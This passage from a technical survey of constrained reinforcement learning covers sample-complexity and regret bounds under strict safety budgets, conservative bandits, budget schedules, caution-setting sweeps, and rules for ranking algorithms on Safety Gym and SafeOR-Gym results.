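For a grid of 100 squares with 4 moves, H = 20 and ε = 1, the relaxed formula gives 3.2 million. The strict formula gives 320 million at ζ = 2 and 5.1 billion at ζ = 0.5. These figures are not predictions of how many episodes a real agent would need.

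The hidden constants can be large. Liu and colleagues' algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimated reward, and one part of the bonus contains a constant of about 60 and a logarithm. For a run of a million episodes on this grid at 95% confidence, that part alone exceeds the highest possible return until the agent has tried an action about 2,900 times in the same square at the same step. However, the formulas cover the hardest problems of a given size, and many real problems are easier. The constants in the two formulas also differ, so a ratio of 100 doesn't mean that strict training takes 100 times as long. The formulas are more useful for showing how the data requirement changes with ζ, which is that halving ζ roughly quadruples it.

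### Whether a better algorithm could avoid the penalty

A cleverer algorithm might in principle need less data. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, ruled this out for the hardest problems by proving that every algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

samples under strict feasibility. They also gave an algorithm that matches this bound. Their setting has no fixed episodes, and future reward and cost are discounted by γ at each step. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of H, and equals 20 when γ = 0.95. The agent also has a simulator that can produce a sample next state for any state and action, so it never has to travel to a state to learn about it.

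Liu and colleagues point out that learning from real episodes can't be easier than learning with such a simulator, because the simulator can generate ordinary episodes. The bound therefore applies to episodes too. After converting it to episodes, they find that it matches their own strict formula, so having to explore doesn't increase the order of growth in the data required.

The same increase in required data appears when the agent runs forever and only its average reward and cost per step matter. Wei, Li and Yang (2025) found in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* that strict feasibility then multiplies the data requirement by 1/ζ², where ζ is now a margin per step. A margin of 2 contacts in 20 steps is 0.1 per step, which again gives a factor of 100. Part of their lower bound applies only to algorithms that sample every state and action equally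 often.

Having several constraints may further increase the amount of data needed. In *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025) derive bounds that grow in proportion to the number of constraints under relaxed feasibility and to its cube under strict feasibility. Three constraints would therefore multiply the strict bound by 27 compared with one. These are upper bounds for one algorithm and don't prove that others need as much data. The cubic growth is probably avoidable, because an earlier strict-feasibility bound that Buckley and colleagues list grows only in proportion to the number of constraints, although it depends more heavily on the horizon.

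Liu and colleagues' algorithm also needs ζ as an input. With a simulator, Vaswani and colleagues can estimate ζ to within a factor of 2. When 1/(1 − γ) = 20 and ε = 1, this takes about 1/400 as many samples as the learning itself. Without a simulator, a designer could train a policy solely to minimise cost, then subtract that policy's cost from the budget. If the cost is measured accurately, imperfect training can only make this estimate of ζ too low, which is the cautious direction.

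### A safe final policy from unsafe training

Strict feasibility applies only to the policy the algorithm returns. Liu and colleagues' algorithm returns a mixture of all the policies used in training, which picks one at random at the start of each episode. Suppose half of those policies average 30 contacts and half average 10. With a budget of 25, the mixture averages 20 and counts as having zero violation, although half of the training episodes used an over-budget policy.

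The calculation with K and Δ depends on later episodes under the tightened budget offsetting earlier excess. The extra data therefore makes the final policy safe on average, but it does not guarantee that any single training episode is safe.

To keep every training episode within its safety budget, an agent needs some prior knowledge, usually a policy already known to be safe. Theorists measure how caution affects performance by regret, the total return lost during learning compared with always following the best policy that meets the constraint. If regret grows as √K over K episodes, the average loss per episode shrinks as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

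### What a known safe policy buys

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, study an agent that starts with a safe policy whose expected cost is at most β. Its margin, m = d − β, may be much smaller than ζ, because the known policy need not be the safest one. When the agent wants to try a new policy with a pessimistic cost estimate w above the budget, it runs the known policy instead with probability

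$$\lambda = \frac{w-d}{w-\beta}.$$

With a budget of 25, a known policy that costs at most 20 and a pessimistic estimate of 45 for the new policy, λ is 0.8. The agent can then try the new policy in 20% of episodes, and the expected cost is at most 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 45 = 25. That share would fall to about 5% if the known policy cost 24, and rise to 56% if the known policy made no contacts.

Each episode meets its budget only on average over this random choice. In the first example, one episode in five runs a policy that might average 45 contacts, yet all five count as safe under the proof. If every policy that runs must be within budget, the designer needs a filter like SOOPER's.

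Earlier algorithms of this kind had regret of order √K/m, so a barely safe starting policy slowed learning throughout. The algorithm Zuo and Stradi propose first searches for a safer policy, staying within budget as it does so, and then uses that policy as its new baseline. Its regret is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{\zeta} + \frac{1}{m\zeta}.$$

Suppose costs are scaled so that an episode's total cost is at most 1, with ζ = 0.1, m = 0.01 and a million episodes. Leaving out constants, regret falls from 100,000 to 11,000, including 1,000 from the search. A poor starting policy therefore delays learning once but does not permanently reduce performance.

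Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. For the search term, they consider an agent with two promising actions, only one of which is safe, that doesn't know which one it is. A policy that is safe in either case can take these actions with a total probability of only about m/ζ, so the agent learns about them slowly.

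*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) splits regret in a similar way. When the agent is too uncertain, it runs the known policy for that episode. The number of these episodes grows with the inverse square of the safety margin but only logarithmically with K. The remaining episodes add regret of order √K, which also grows as the margin shrinks.

Both of those regret bounds come from problems with simple structure. SOOPER's applies to continuous states and actions. In addition to its safety guarantee, Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret over N episodes is at most of order

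$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

where Γ is the most information that the agent's data could provide about the environment's dynamics. The average loss shrinks only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N. Very smooth dynamics satisfy this, but for rougher dynamics the bound can grow faster than N itself, in which case it guarantees nothing about learning. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on Γ in this way.

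### Conservative bandits and a floor under return

Sometimes the harm to avoid is simply poor performance. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new web pages but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. A bandit problem has no states: the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In the conservative version, one option is a familiar default with average reward μ₀, and after every round t the agent's total expected reward must satisfy

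$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t,$$

where I is the option chosen in round s and α is the fraction the company can afford to lose.

With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, each round with the default adds 0.05 to a reserve, and each trial of the worst possible option, which earns nothing, subtracts 0.45. Nine rounds with the default therefore offset one such trial, but only if they come first.

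A simple method, BudgetFirst, uses the default until the reserve can cover all the losses a standard algorithm might later incur. This multiplies worst-case regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example. Conservative UCB explores sooner. In each round it considers the option with the highest plausible reward, and takes it if a pessimistic estimate of the reserve would stay at or above zero. Otherwise it uses the default. Wu and colleagues prove that Conservative UCB adds a term to regret instead of multiplying it, and that no algorithm can avoid such a term in the worst case.

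The lower bound holds even if the company checks its revenue only at the end. So when average rewards are fixed, the penalty for meeting the revenue floor after every round grows no faster than the penalty for meeting it only at the end. When rewards can change arbitrarily, the algorithm's penalty is higher.

In the experiments in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), UCB, the standard algorithm with no floor constraint, explored heavily at the start and fell well below the floor. Algorithms that had to meet the floor at all times never fell below it, but they had some extra regret. Variants that had to meet the floor only at checkpoints dropped below it in between.

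### Shrinking the safety margin over time

An agent without a known safe policy can't guarantee a safe first episode, but it can stop violations from accumulating. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) presents FlexDOME, an algorithm that tightens the budget by a margin that starts large and shrinks in proportion to k^(−1/6), where k is the episode number. This margin has to exceed the error in each later episode, whereas Liu and colleagues' fixed Δ only has to offset the total error. FlexDOME's errors shrink at about the same rate as its margin, so once the margin exceeds them, it can stay larger. Extra terms in the objective also damp the swings that multipliers tend to cause.

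Non-cancelling violation then stays nearly constant however long training continues, but the margin can reduce the return in each episode by as much as H/ζ times its size. Summing k^(−1/6) over K episodes gives about 1.2K^(5/6), so regret is of order K^(5/6). For a million episodes, K^(5/6) is 100,000 and √K is 1,000. Halving the average loss takes 64 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many when regret grows as √K.

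A "nearly constant" bound on violations can still be large, because the proof allows violations of up to H per episode during an initial period whose length grows at least with the ninth power of H. For H = 20, that factor alone is 512 billion, which makes the initial period longer than any practical training run.

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps. Its violation stayed near zero while two other algorithms' violations kept growing, and with a fixed budget its return was slightly lower than the better of the two. But the team multiplied the margin by 0.00001 because the theoretical value was too conservative. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the design, but it does little to show that the theorem's own settings are usable.

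FlexDOME can also return a single policy instead of a mixture. With suitable settings, its current policy is within ε of the best return and within budget after on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Liu and colleagues' formula for strict safety grows only as 1/ε², but it applies to a mixture.

### How the violation measure changes the guarantee

Suppose a theorem limits total violation over K episodes to √K, which is 1,000 contacts for a million episodes. If the measure is cancelling, this puts no useful limit on how many episodes exceed the budget. If it is non-cancelling, at most 1,000 episodes, or 0.1%, can exceed the budget by one contact or more. The excess contacts could still all come at the start, for example in 50 episodes that each exceed the budget by 20.

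Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, note that a bound on non-cancelling violation also bounds cancelling violation, but the reverse doesn't generally hold. The table compares non-cancelling guarantees from 2026, leaving out constants, logarithms and problem size.

| Source | Regret | Violation | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | √K | √K | Known features that make costs and dynamics linear |
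| Pandit and colleagues | √K/ζ | √K | A choice among ready-made controllers, and accurate predictions of their costs |
| Zuo, Wang and He | K^(5/6) | Nearly constant | Some policy with room below the budget, not known in advance |
| Zuo and Stradi | √K/ζ + 1/(mζ) | 0 | A known safe policy |

The Slater constant, ζ, matters less when some violation is acceptable. It appears in neither of Yu and colleagues' bounds, which hold even if no policy stays strictly below the budget. In Pandit and colleagues' analysis, a small ζ raises the bound on regret but doesn't change the bound on violation. A small ζ may therefore slow learning, but it need not cause more harm. In Zuo and Stradi's setting, where no violation is acceptable, the regret of even the best possible algorithm depends on ζ.

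Even with a non-cancelling total, costs can offset each other within an episode. In the first version of Pandit and colleagues' problem, cost is an average over operating conditions, so a controller could exceed the budget in high winds if it stayed well below it on calm days. They also give a version that applies the budget to each condition separately, with the same rates of growth.

### Assumptions that fail with neural networks

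Liu and colleagues' formulas depend on the number of states, S, and assume that the agent can visit them repeatedly. The number of possible greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, the size SOOPER used in one experiment, has almost 10,000 digits. A neural network learns from such images by treating similar ones alike, which the formulas don't account for. Replacing S with the number of weights in the network would not be justified.

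Theories that allow for similarity rely on other assumptions. Yu and colleagues assume that the designer knows in advance which features make costs and dynamics linear, and that the agent sees the complete reward and cost functions after each episode. But a neural network has to learn useful features during training, and a robot observes costs only for the actions it takes. Pandit and colleagues assume that the prediction method can represent the true cost function and that its errors add up slowly. Neural networks can represent a huge range of functions, but researchers usually can't guarantee how quickly their errors will shrink on data that changes as the agent learns.

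The proofs also assume far more computation than is feasible in deep reinforcement learning. Before each training episode, Liu and colleagues' algorithm finds the exact best policy for each multiplier in a long series. For H = 20, ζ = 2 and ε = 1, that is about 4 million policies, ignoring constants. Deep reinforcement learning instead updates a neural network with a few approximate steps between batches of data.

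Another difficulty is that SOOPER's regret bound requires an upper limit on how complicated the true dynamics are. Fiedler and colleagues found that nobody knows how to work out this kind of number for a real safety function. The initial safe policy also needs a reliable limit on its cost, but a policy tested only in a simulator may incur a higher cost on the real machine.

Designers therefore need to measure how a tight budget affects an agent that uses neural networks. They can train the same agent in a simulator with several budgets and record how many episodes each run takes to reach a chosen share of the best return found within its budget.

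## Choosing how cautious the agent should be

A designer can sweep any caution setting in a simulator, whether it is a budget, a threshold, a pessimism weight or a multiplier, to measure how much return and learning speed the agent loses at each level of caution. The designer has to decide first how much harm is acceptable, because the sweep can't determine that.

### A procedure

1. Set a limit on harm for the whole training run. Consider how bad one failure would be and how many the project could accept. If even one failure is unacceptable, a sweep can't justify the setting by itself, and the agent also needs a shield or a fallback policy.
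2. Check how reliable the safety margin is by comparing predictions with outcomes for the actions that the agent accepted. If those actions fail more often than predicted, correct the estimates or try only stricter settings.
3. Sweep the setting in simulation. Change nothing else, space the values by a constant factor, and train several runs at each value.
4. Plot the final return, the total harm during training, and the number of episodes the agent takes to reach a fixed return.
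5. Choose by a rule written down before the sweep. Rule out every setting whose harm could plausibly exceed the limit, then take the one with the highest return. If several are about equal, take the least harmful.
6. Record the values tried, the results, the rule, and what would lead the team to change the setting.

Suppose the vase-avoiding robot trains for 1,000 episodes and its owners accept at most 100 contacts in total. The table gives invented averages over five runs.

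| Pessimism weight | Final return | Contacts in training | Episodes to reach a return of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6 | 900 | 260 |
| 0.5 | 15.0 | 400 | 210 |
| 1 | 14.8 | 150 | 230 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 60 | 300 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 35 | 700 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 30 | Never |

Weights of 2 and above keep the contacts within the limit, and 2 gives the highest return among them. A weight of 0 is worse than 0.5 on all three measures. Raising the weight from 4 to 8 prevents five contacts but loses two thirds of the return.

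This choice depends on how accurate the simulator is. If the real robot makes twice as many contacts as the simulated one, a weight of 2 leads to 120 contacts, and the owners should use 4. They can prepare for such a mismatch by repeating the sweep with disturbances. Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER in a similar way on five tasks, adding random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. The starting policies had trained without these errors, yet SOOPER stayed within its budget and performed about as well as before.

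*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of a written rule. The researchers tried eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000, discarded those that clearly lowered the return, and chose the remaining one with the fewest violations. On a task in which a car drives to a goal, no multiplier passed, so they used 0.3, whose return came closest. This rule gives return priority over reducing harm. For a machine that could injure someone, the limit on harm should come first.

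That limit may be too tight for the task. In work on learned costs, Li and colleagues gave six tasks the same budget of 20. Returns on box-pushing and button-pressing fell to near zero for every algorithm, including one that trained on the true cost. They conclude that each task needs its own budget, which makes sense for comparing algorithms. But if a cost of 20 is the most harm anyone should accept, the near-zero returns mean the robot is not ready for the task, and a looser budget would only hide that.

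### What sweeps have found

Wendl and colleagues varied SOOPER's pessimism weight in a task where the agent swings up a pole on a cart. Higher weights made the agent meet its constraint more consistently without a significant loss of performance, although lower weights gave somewhat higher returns.

The safety proof includes a formula for this weight, but it can give very large values. With a discount factor of 0.99, five state variables, an error bar of two standard deviations, a noise level of 0.1 and costs of at most 1 per step, the formula gives about 6,400. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add 6.4 contacts to the estimated cost of each step. A designer therefore has to find a workable weight by experiment.

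SOOPER was also tested on a goal-reaching task with three starting policies, each trained with a different level of conservatism. Their initial returns differed, but SOOPER stayed within its budget and reached optimal performance with all three, so an overcautious start lowered return only temporarily. An unsafe starting policy would break the assumption behind SOOPER's guarantee, so if in doubt, a designer should make the starting policy more conservative.

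SB-TRPO has a setting called the safety bias. The algorithm changes the policy in small updates, and for each one it estimates the largest cost reduction that an update of that size could achieve. The safety bias is the fraction of this reduction that the update must achieve. Within that requirement, the algorithm tries to increase return. For example, if the safest possible update would remove 4 contacts per episode, a bias of 0.75 requires an update that removes at least 3.

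Wagner and colleagues varied the bias from 0.6 to 0.9 and found that the resulting policies lay close to a straight line when they plotted reward against safety. Each further gain in safety therefore reduced reward by about the same amount. Many trade-off curves have a bend, beyond which a little more safety means giving up much more reward, and the bend is a natural place to stop. A straight line has no such point, so the designer has to choose based on how bad the harm is.

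Wagner and colleagues conclude that SB-TRPO is not overly sensitive to the bias, but their results for a version with learned critics suggest that it can be. The table uses two measures introduced earlier with SB-TRPO. Safe reward counts every unsafe episode as zero, and safety probability is the share of episodes with no cost.

| Task | Safe reward, bias 0.75 | Safe reward, bias 0.8 | Safety probability, bias 0.75 | Safety probability, bias 0.8 |
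|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaching a goal | 5.9 | 2.3 | 40% | 62% |
| Simple robot reaching a goal | 5.0 | 1.7 | 51% | 69% |
| Car driving in a circle | 10.2 | 8.0 | 96% | 99% |

On the two goal-reaching tasks, raising the bias by 0.05 cut the safe reward by more than 60%. With a bias of 0.75, the version without critics had a safe reward of 1.4 and a safety probability of 66% on the first task. The same bias therefore produced quite different levels of caution in two versions of the algorithm, so a designer who changes the implementation should repeat the sweep.

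The effect of a setting also varies between tasks. When Wagner and colleagues raised CPO's budget from 0 to 15, its safety probability fell from 99% to 54% on the circle task and from 99% to 0.1% on a swimming task.

### Moving along the curve or shifting it

A sweep traces a trade-off curve between return and harm for one algorithm. A stricter setting moves the agent along this curve, making it safer but usually lowering its return. A better algorithm can shift the whole curve, giving more return for the same harm.

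Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (*SHAPO*, 2026) tested for such a shift. They trained the PID version of a Lagrangian algorithm with several starting multipliers, with and without their modification, SHAPO. Changing the starting multiplier moved the original algorithm along its curve. Adding SHAPO improved the trade-off at every value they tried.

Before each update, SHAPO finds a slightly altered policy that should perform worse than the current one. It works out which change would improve the altered policy, then applies that change to the current policy. This gives rare bad actions more influence on learning and rare good ones less. In a simplified case that Mani and colleagues analyse, if an action three standard deviations from the policy's average turns out badly, SHAPO's correction is 30% larger than usual. If the action turns out well, the update in its favour is 24% smaller. These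 figures use a fairly large alteration. With the size that most often worked best in the experiments, both differences would be about 4%.

The comparison somewhat favours SHAPO, because the researchers tuned its settings but left the original algorithm at values that others had already optimised. Still, an improvement across the whole sweep is better evidence than an improvement at one setting, which could have come from moving along the same trade-off curve between safety and performance. SHAPO also adds another caution setting, the size of the alteration. Too small an alteration had no effect, and too large a one made training unstable.

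Better information can also improve the trade-off between safety and task performance. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) added learned information about each state's safety to what the agent observes. This improved task performance and reduced violations during training.

### Whether caution always slows learning

Strict settings can slow learning. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), agents with very low cost thresholds explored little and barely improved, while higher thresholds sharply increased violations. One version estimated the long-term cost of its policy, which was high at first because the policy was still unsafe. The agent learned little until this estimate fell below the threshold.

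Caution can even prevent an agent from ever learning the task. Wagner and colleagues give an example that amounts to a room with a reward, one safe action and one unsafe action. The best policy always enters and then acts safely. With a safety bias of 1, every update has to reduce cost as much as possible, so the agent never becomes more likely to enter, because entering exposes it to the unsafe action. An agent that initially enters half the time can therefore never earn more than half the best return. With a bias below 1, an ideal version of the algorithm eventually learns the best policy.

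But in some experiments, more cautious agents learned faster. Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to PPO on three simulated robots with no explicit safety constraint. Ant and Walker2d, whose episodes end when they fall, fell less with SHAPO and learned more from the same number of steps. SHAPO made little difference with the standard HalfCheetah, whose episodes do not end early. This supports the explanation that falls waste data. If a robot always falls within the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode, it never practises the other 900.

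A safe starting policy can also speed up learning. Wendl and colleagues trained a policy to reach a goal, then halved the size of the goal to make it harder to find. They compared four ways of learning the new task in 200 episodes.

| Where the new policy starts | Fallback policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From the old policy | Old policy | Fastest learning |
| From the old policy | Braking | Safe but slower |
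| From scratch | Old policy | Did not converge |
| From scratch | Braking | Did not converge |

Having the old policy as a fallback was not enough when the new policy started from scratch. The benefit came mainly from what the old policy had already learned about reaching goals. Braking keeps the robot safe but does not bring it closer to the goal, which may explain the slower learning in the second row. That row's different algorithm, SAILR, may also have contributed.

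COX-Q, which limits exploration by predicted cost, provides weaker evidence. Li and colleagues report that it needed less data to learn than several standard constrained algorithms on the tasks with a speed limit, where it mostly kept to its budget during training. They attribute this partly to its reuse of stored data, which the standard algorithms can't do. The result shows that an agent can control cost and still learn quickly, but not that controlling cost made it learn faster.

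Whether caution slows learning depends on the data it prevents the agent from collecting. An agent that has already fallen many times in one place would learn little from falling there again, but it loses a lot if the safety test blocks the only route to something it needs to learn, as in the example of the room.

### Schedules that loosen or tighten

The right level of caution may change during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) introduced Simmer, which starts with a strict budget and gradually loosens it. On Safety Gym tasks, Simmer raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. It generally had a lower cost rate than the PID version of a Lagrangian algorithm and earned similar returns, but it needed more data because the agent in effect learned a series of policies, one for each budget. A lower starting budget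 reduced the initial burst of violations but did not eliminate it.

Simmer also tells the agent how much of its budget remains, and the Safety Gym comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of the schedule. On a pendulum task with a limit on average cost, knowing the remaining budget was enough to prevent almost all violations, and Sootla and colleagues say their more elaborate schedules were unnecessary there. Those schedules raise the budget when the agent's recent cost is well below it and lower the budget when the cost is well above it. They were more useful when every episode had to stay within the budget, and greatly reduced the number that did not.

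Other researchers start with a loose budget and tighten it. In *Safety Modulation* (2025), the budget in epoch e, or round e of training, is

$$d_e = \Big(\eta - (\eta-1)\,\frac{\min(e,E)}{E}\Big)\,d,$$

where d is the final budget, η > 1 sets the starting budget and E is the number of epochs over which it falls. With d = 25, η = 2 and E = 100, the budget starts at 50, reaches 37.5 after 50 epochs and stays at 25 from epoch 100. The paper gives two reasons for starting loose. The cost critic is unreliable at first and may penalise harmless actions, and an agent that settles into a safe region too early may never learn the task properly.

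Zhang and colleagues start the budget at the agent's current cost and lower it smoothly. They found that enforcing the final budget from the start can cause sharp spikes in cost and large swings in the multiplier, because an untrained policy is far from meeting it. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) first concentrates on return and leaves its budgets unchanged to encourage exploration. It then alternates between raising return within a cost budget and lowering cost while maintaining return, adjusting both budgets during training.

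The budget can also change with the agent's progress instead of on a fixed schedule. If an untrained agent almost never completes the task within the final budget, training under that budget gives it almost nothing to learn from. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) therefore keeps the budget as close as possible to the final one while still letting the agent succeed often enough to learn.

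Starting with loose safety limits makes sense in a simulator, where early violations do no damage and only the final policy matters. If the agent trains on a real machine, strict initial limits are better, even if it then needs more data. SafeExplorer tightly limits how far the agent can stray early in training for the same reason.

The direction of the schedule may matter less than having some caution throughout. Mani and colleagues tried both keeping SHAPO's alteration at a fixed size and shrinking it as data accumulated, and both versions did better than the original algorithm. In their theory, a fixed size means growing pessimism. With their most common setting, the agent plans for a result at about the 33rd percentile after 1,000 steps and the 2nd percentile after 20,000. After 10 million steps, it would plan for a result 45 standard deviations below average, so these percentiles can't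 be taken literally. The calculation treats every step as independent evidence, although successive steps are closely related.

### Signs that the setting is wrong

A sweep may not match real training, so the designer should also watch for signs of too much or too little caution. Each sign could also have another cause.

| Sign | What it suggests | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cost stays far below budget while return stops rising | Too much caution | The best policy happens to be very safe |
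| The agent uses the fallback policy as often as ever | Too much caution | Training does not discourage the agent from triggering it |
| The safe region stops growing | Too much caution | The agent explores too little, or everything outside is unsafe |
| Cost spikes early in training | Too little caution | The designer imposed a strict budget too abruptly |
| The multiplier keeps rising | Too little caution | No policy can meet the budget |
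| The agent fails in states rated safe | Too little caution | The critic is wrong about those states |

The simplest test for unused budget is to loosen the setting slightly in simulation. If return does not rise, the stricter setting was not reducing it.

In SOOPER's experiments, the agent used the fallback policy less as training went on. In a version that did not end planned episodes when an action would trigger the fallback policy, the agent continued to incur high costs on two tasks. An agent that constantly uses the fallback policy may therefore need a change in training rather than a looser safety test.

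A safe region can stop growing because the agent has too little incentive to explore. When Wendl and colleagues varied the exploration bonus in SOOPER's objective, average regret was lowest at an intermediate value. The agent failed to expand the safe region when the bonus was small and spent too much time exploring when it was large. If the safe region stops growing, the designer should try a larger bonus before weakening the safety test.

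A multiplier that rises early in training is normal. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) used one to train a model that responds to text and images. The original model was unsafe, so the multiplier quickly reached its upper limit and stayed there for a while. It then oscillated while cost was near the budget and finally fell to zero. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, the average multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of its upper limit, within three episodes on most tasks, then slowly declined. A multiplier that is still rising late in training, or never leaves its upper limit, is more worrying, unless the budget is zero. In that case cost is never below budget, so the multiplier can only go up, as Wagner and colleagues point out.

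Failures in states rated safe are the most serious sign, because they show that the safety test is wrong. To address this, Gao and colleagues' MICE algorithm stores unsafe states and raises the estimated cost of states that resemble them. It compares each state with the 10 most similar ones in its memory. Comparing more states made the policy safer but increased the computing time. A stricter threshold would also prevent some of these failures, but it would make the agent more cautious everywhere, including where its estimates were already accurate.

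## Comparing algorithms that trade safety against reward

Choosing between algorithms requires a rule for ranking their results, because the algorithm with the higher return often does more harm. The table lists five rules. R is return, C is cost, d is the budget, and V is violation, the amount by which C exceeds d.

| Rule | How it ranks algorithms | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint first | Discard any with C > d, then take the highest R | Return, but only within the budget |
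| Pareto comparison | Discard any that another beats on one measure and at least equals on the other | Being unbeaten, so several often remain |
| Weighted score | Take the highest αR − (1 − α)V, for one weight α or for many | Return and low violation, at a fixed rate of exchange |
| Hypervolume | Take the largest area that an algorithm's policies dominate | A wide range of good compromises |
| DSRL convention | Rescale R, divide C by d, then put the constraint first | The same as constraint first, in units that allow averaging over tasks |

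Hypervolume applies to a set of policies, such as those from a sweep. The evaluator plots cost against return and picks a reference point with a high cost c₀ and a low return r₀. Each policy dominates the rectangle between itself and that point. If the Pareto-efficient policies have costs c₁ < c₂ < … < cₙ and returns r₁ < r₂ < … < rₙ, the total area is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_{i+1}-c_i)(r_i-r_0), \qquad c_{n+1}=c_0.$$

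Suppose algorithm P produces policies with returns of 6, 12 and 16 at 10, 24 and 50 contacts, and algorithm Q produces policies with returns of 11 and 16 at 20 and 30 contacts. With a reference point of 60 contacts and zero return, P's hypervolume is 556 and Q's is 590. But a designer with a budget of 25 contacts should choose P, whose best return within that budget is 12, compared with 11 for Q. Moving the reference point to 25 contacts puts P ahead by 96 to 55, although most of P's hypervolume then comes from its most cautious policy, which this designer would not use. Hypervolume is more useful to someone who does not yet know the budget.

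### One set of results, several winners

The first Safety Gym results, from 2019, show how much the choice of rule matters. Ray and colleagues tested two unconstrained algorithms, PPO and TRPO, a version of each with an adjusted multiplier, and CPO, which calculates a new penalty at every update. To average over 18 tasks, they divided each result by PPO's result on the same task:

$$\bar R = \frac{R}{R_{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \bar V = \frac{\max(0,\,C-d)}{\max(10^{-6},\,C_{\text{PPO}}-d)}.$$

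With the budget of 25, an algorithm that averages 30 contacts on a task where PPO averages 75 has a normalised violation of (30 − 25)/(75 − 25) = 0.1. The normalised cost rate is the algorithm's cost rate divided by PPO's.

| Algorithm, from lowest to highest violation | Violation | Return | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.331 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.24 | 0.245 |
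| CPO | 0.593 | 0.784 | 0.646 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.132 | 1.094 | 1.004 |

A Pareto comparison of return and violation eliminates only PPO-Lagrangian, which TRPO-Lagrangian beats on both. With a weighted score, TRPO-Lagrangian ranks first until the weight on return reaches about 0.56, CPO ranks first from there to about 0.635, and TRPO ranks first above that. PPO is Pareto-efficient but never ranks first, because it lies in a non-convex part of the Pareto front, like action B in the earlier example.

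Which algorithm has the largest hypervolume also depends on the reference point, even when each algorithm counts as a single point. With a reference return of zero, TRPO-Lagrangian ranks first if the reference violation is 0.6, CPO if it is 1.2 and TRPO if it is 3. The reference point therefore weights safety against reward, as α does, but less visibly.

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that violates the constraint below every agent that meets it. When averaging over tasks, they require a violation of zero or within noise of zero, which only the two Lagrangian algorithms achieve. Ray and colleagues then compare the return and cost rate of these two after equal amounts of training. TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate, so neither dominates.

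The choice of tasks can break that tie. Ray and colleagues suggest six tasks for researchers with limited computing power. On those six, TRPO-Lagrangian has a return of 0.565 and a cost rate of 0.322, compared with 0.38 and 0.323 for PPO-Lagrangian. A team that ran only these tasks would therefore report that TRPO-Lagrangian dominates, although its cost rate is lower by only 0.001.

If the budget marks the most harm anyone should accept, comparing algorithms on the constraint first is the right starting point. A weighted score would let CPO win even though its violation is more than half as large as PPO's. The remaining weakness is that "within noise of zero" has no fixed meaning. An average violation of 0.026 over 18 tasks could come from tiny excesses on every task, or from one task with 47% of PPO's excess and none on the others.

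### Sweeping the weight

Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) built *SafeOR-Gym*, a benchmark of nine environments based on industrial planning problems, such as scheduling a chemical plant or running a power grid. They tested eight constrained algorithms with a budget of 25 and ranked them in three steps instead of choosing a single weight.

1. Keep the algorithms that are Pareto-efficient in reward and violation.
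2. Rescale reward and violation to run from 0 to 1 within each environment, and compute the weighted score for 101 values of α from 0 to 1.
3. Name as best the algorithm that leads over the largest share of those values.

No algorithm was best in all eight versions of the environments in the main comparison, but TRPO-Lagrangian was Pareto-efficient in seven and best in three, more than any other algorithm. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute this to its combination of small, cautious updates and an adjusted multiplier.

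The sweep can still rank an unsafe algorithm first. In one environment, the agent schedules production and maintenance for three compressors that must meet daily demand. The table shows the Pareto-efficient algorithms. The last column is calculated assuming that the rescaling runs from the lowest to the highest value among all eight algorithms.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost | Weights on return where it leads |
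|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −1,273 | 20 | 0 to 0.36 |
| FOCOPS | −1,143 | 616 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-PID | −274 | 11,461 | 0.60 to 1 |

The two versions of SAC lead over the widest range, so the procedure ranks them first, even though their cost is more than 450 times the budget. Of the eight algorithms, only TRPO-Lagrangian stays within the budget. The reward is the negative of what the plant spends on production and outside supplies, so an agent can raise it by failing to meet demand. Ramanujam and colleagues found that SAC-Lagrangian had the highest rates of unmet demand and maintenance failures.

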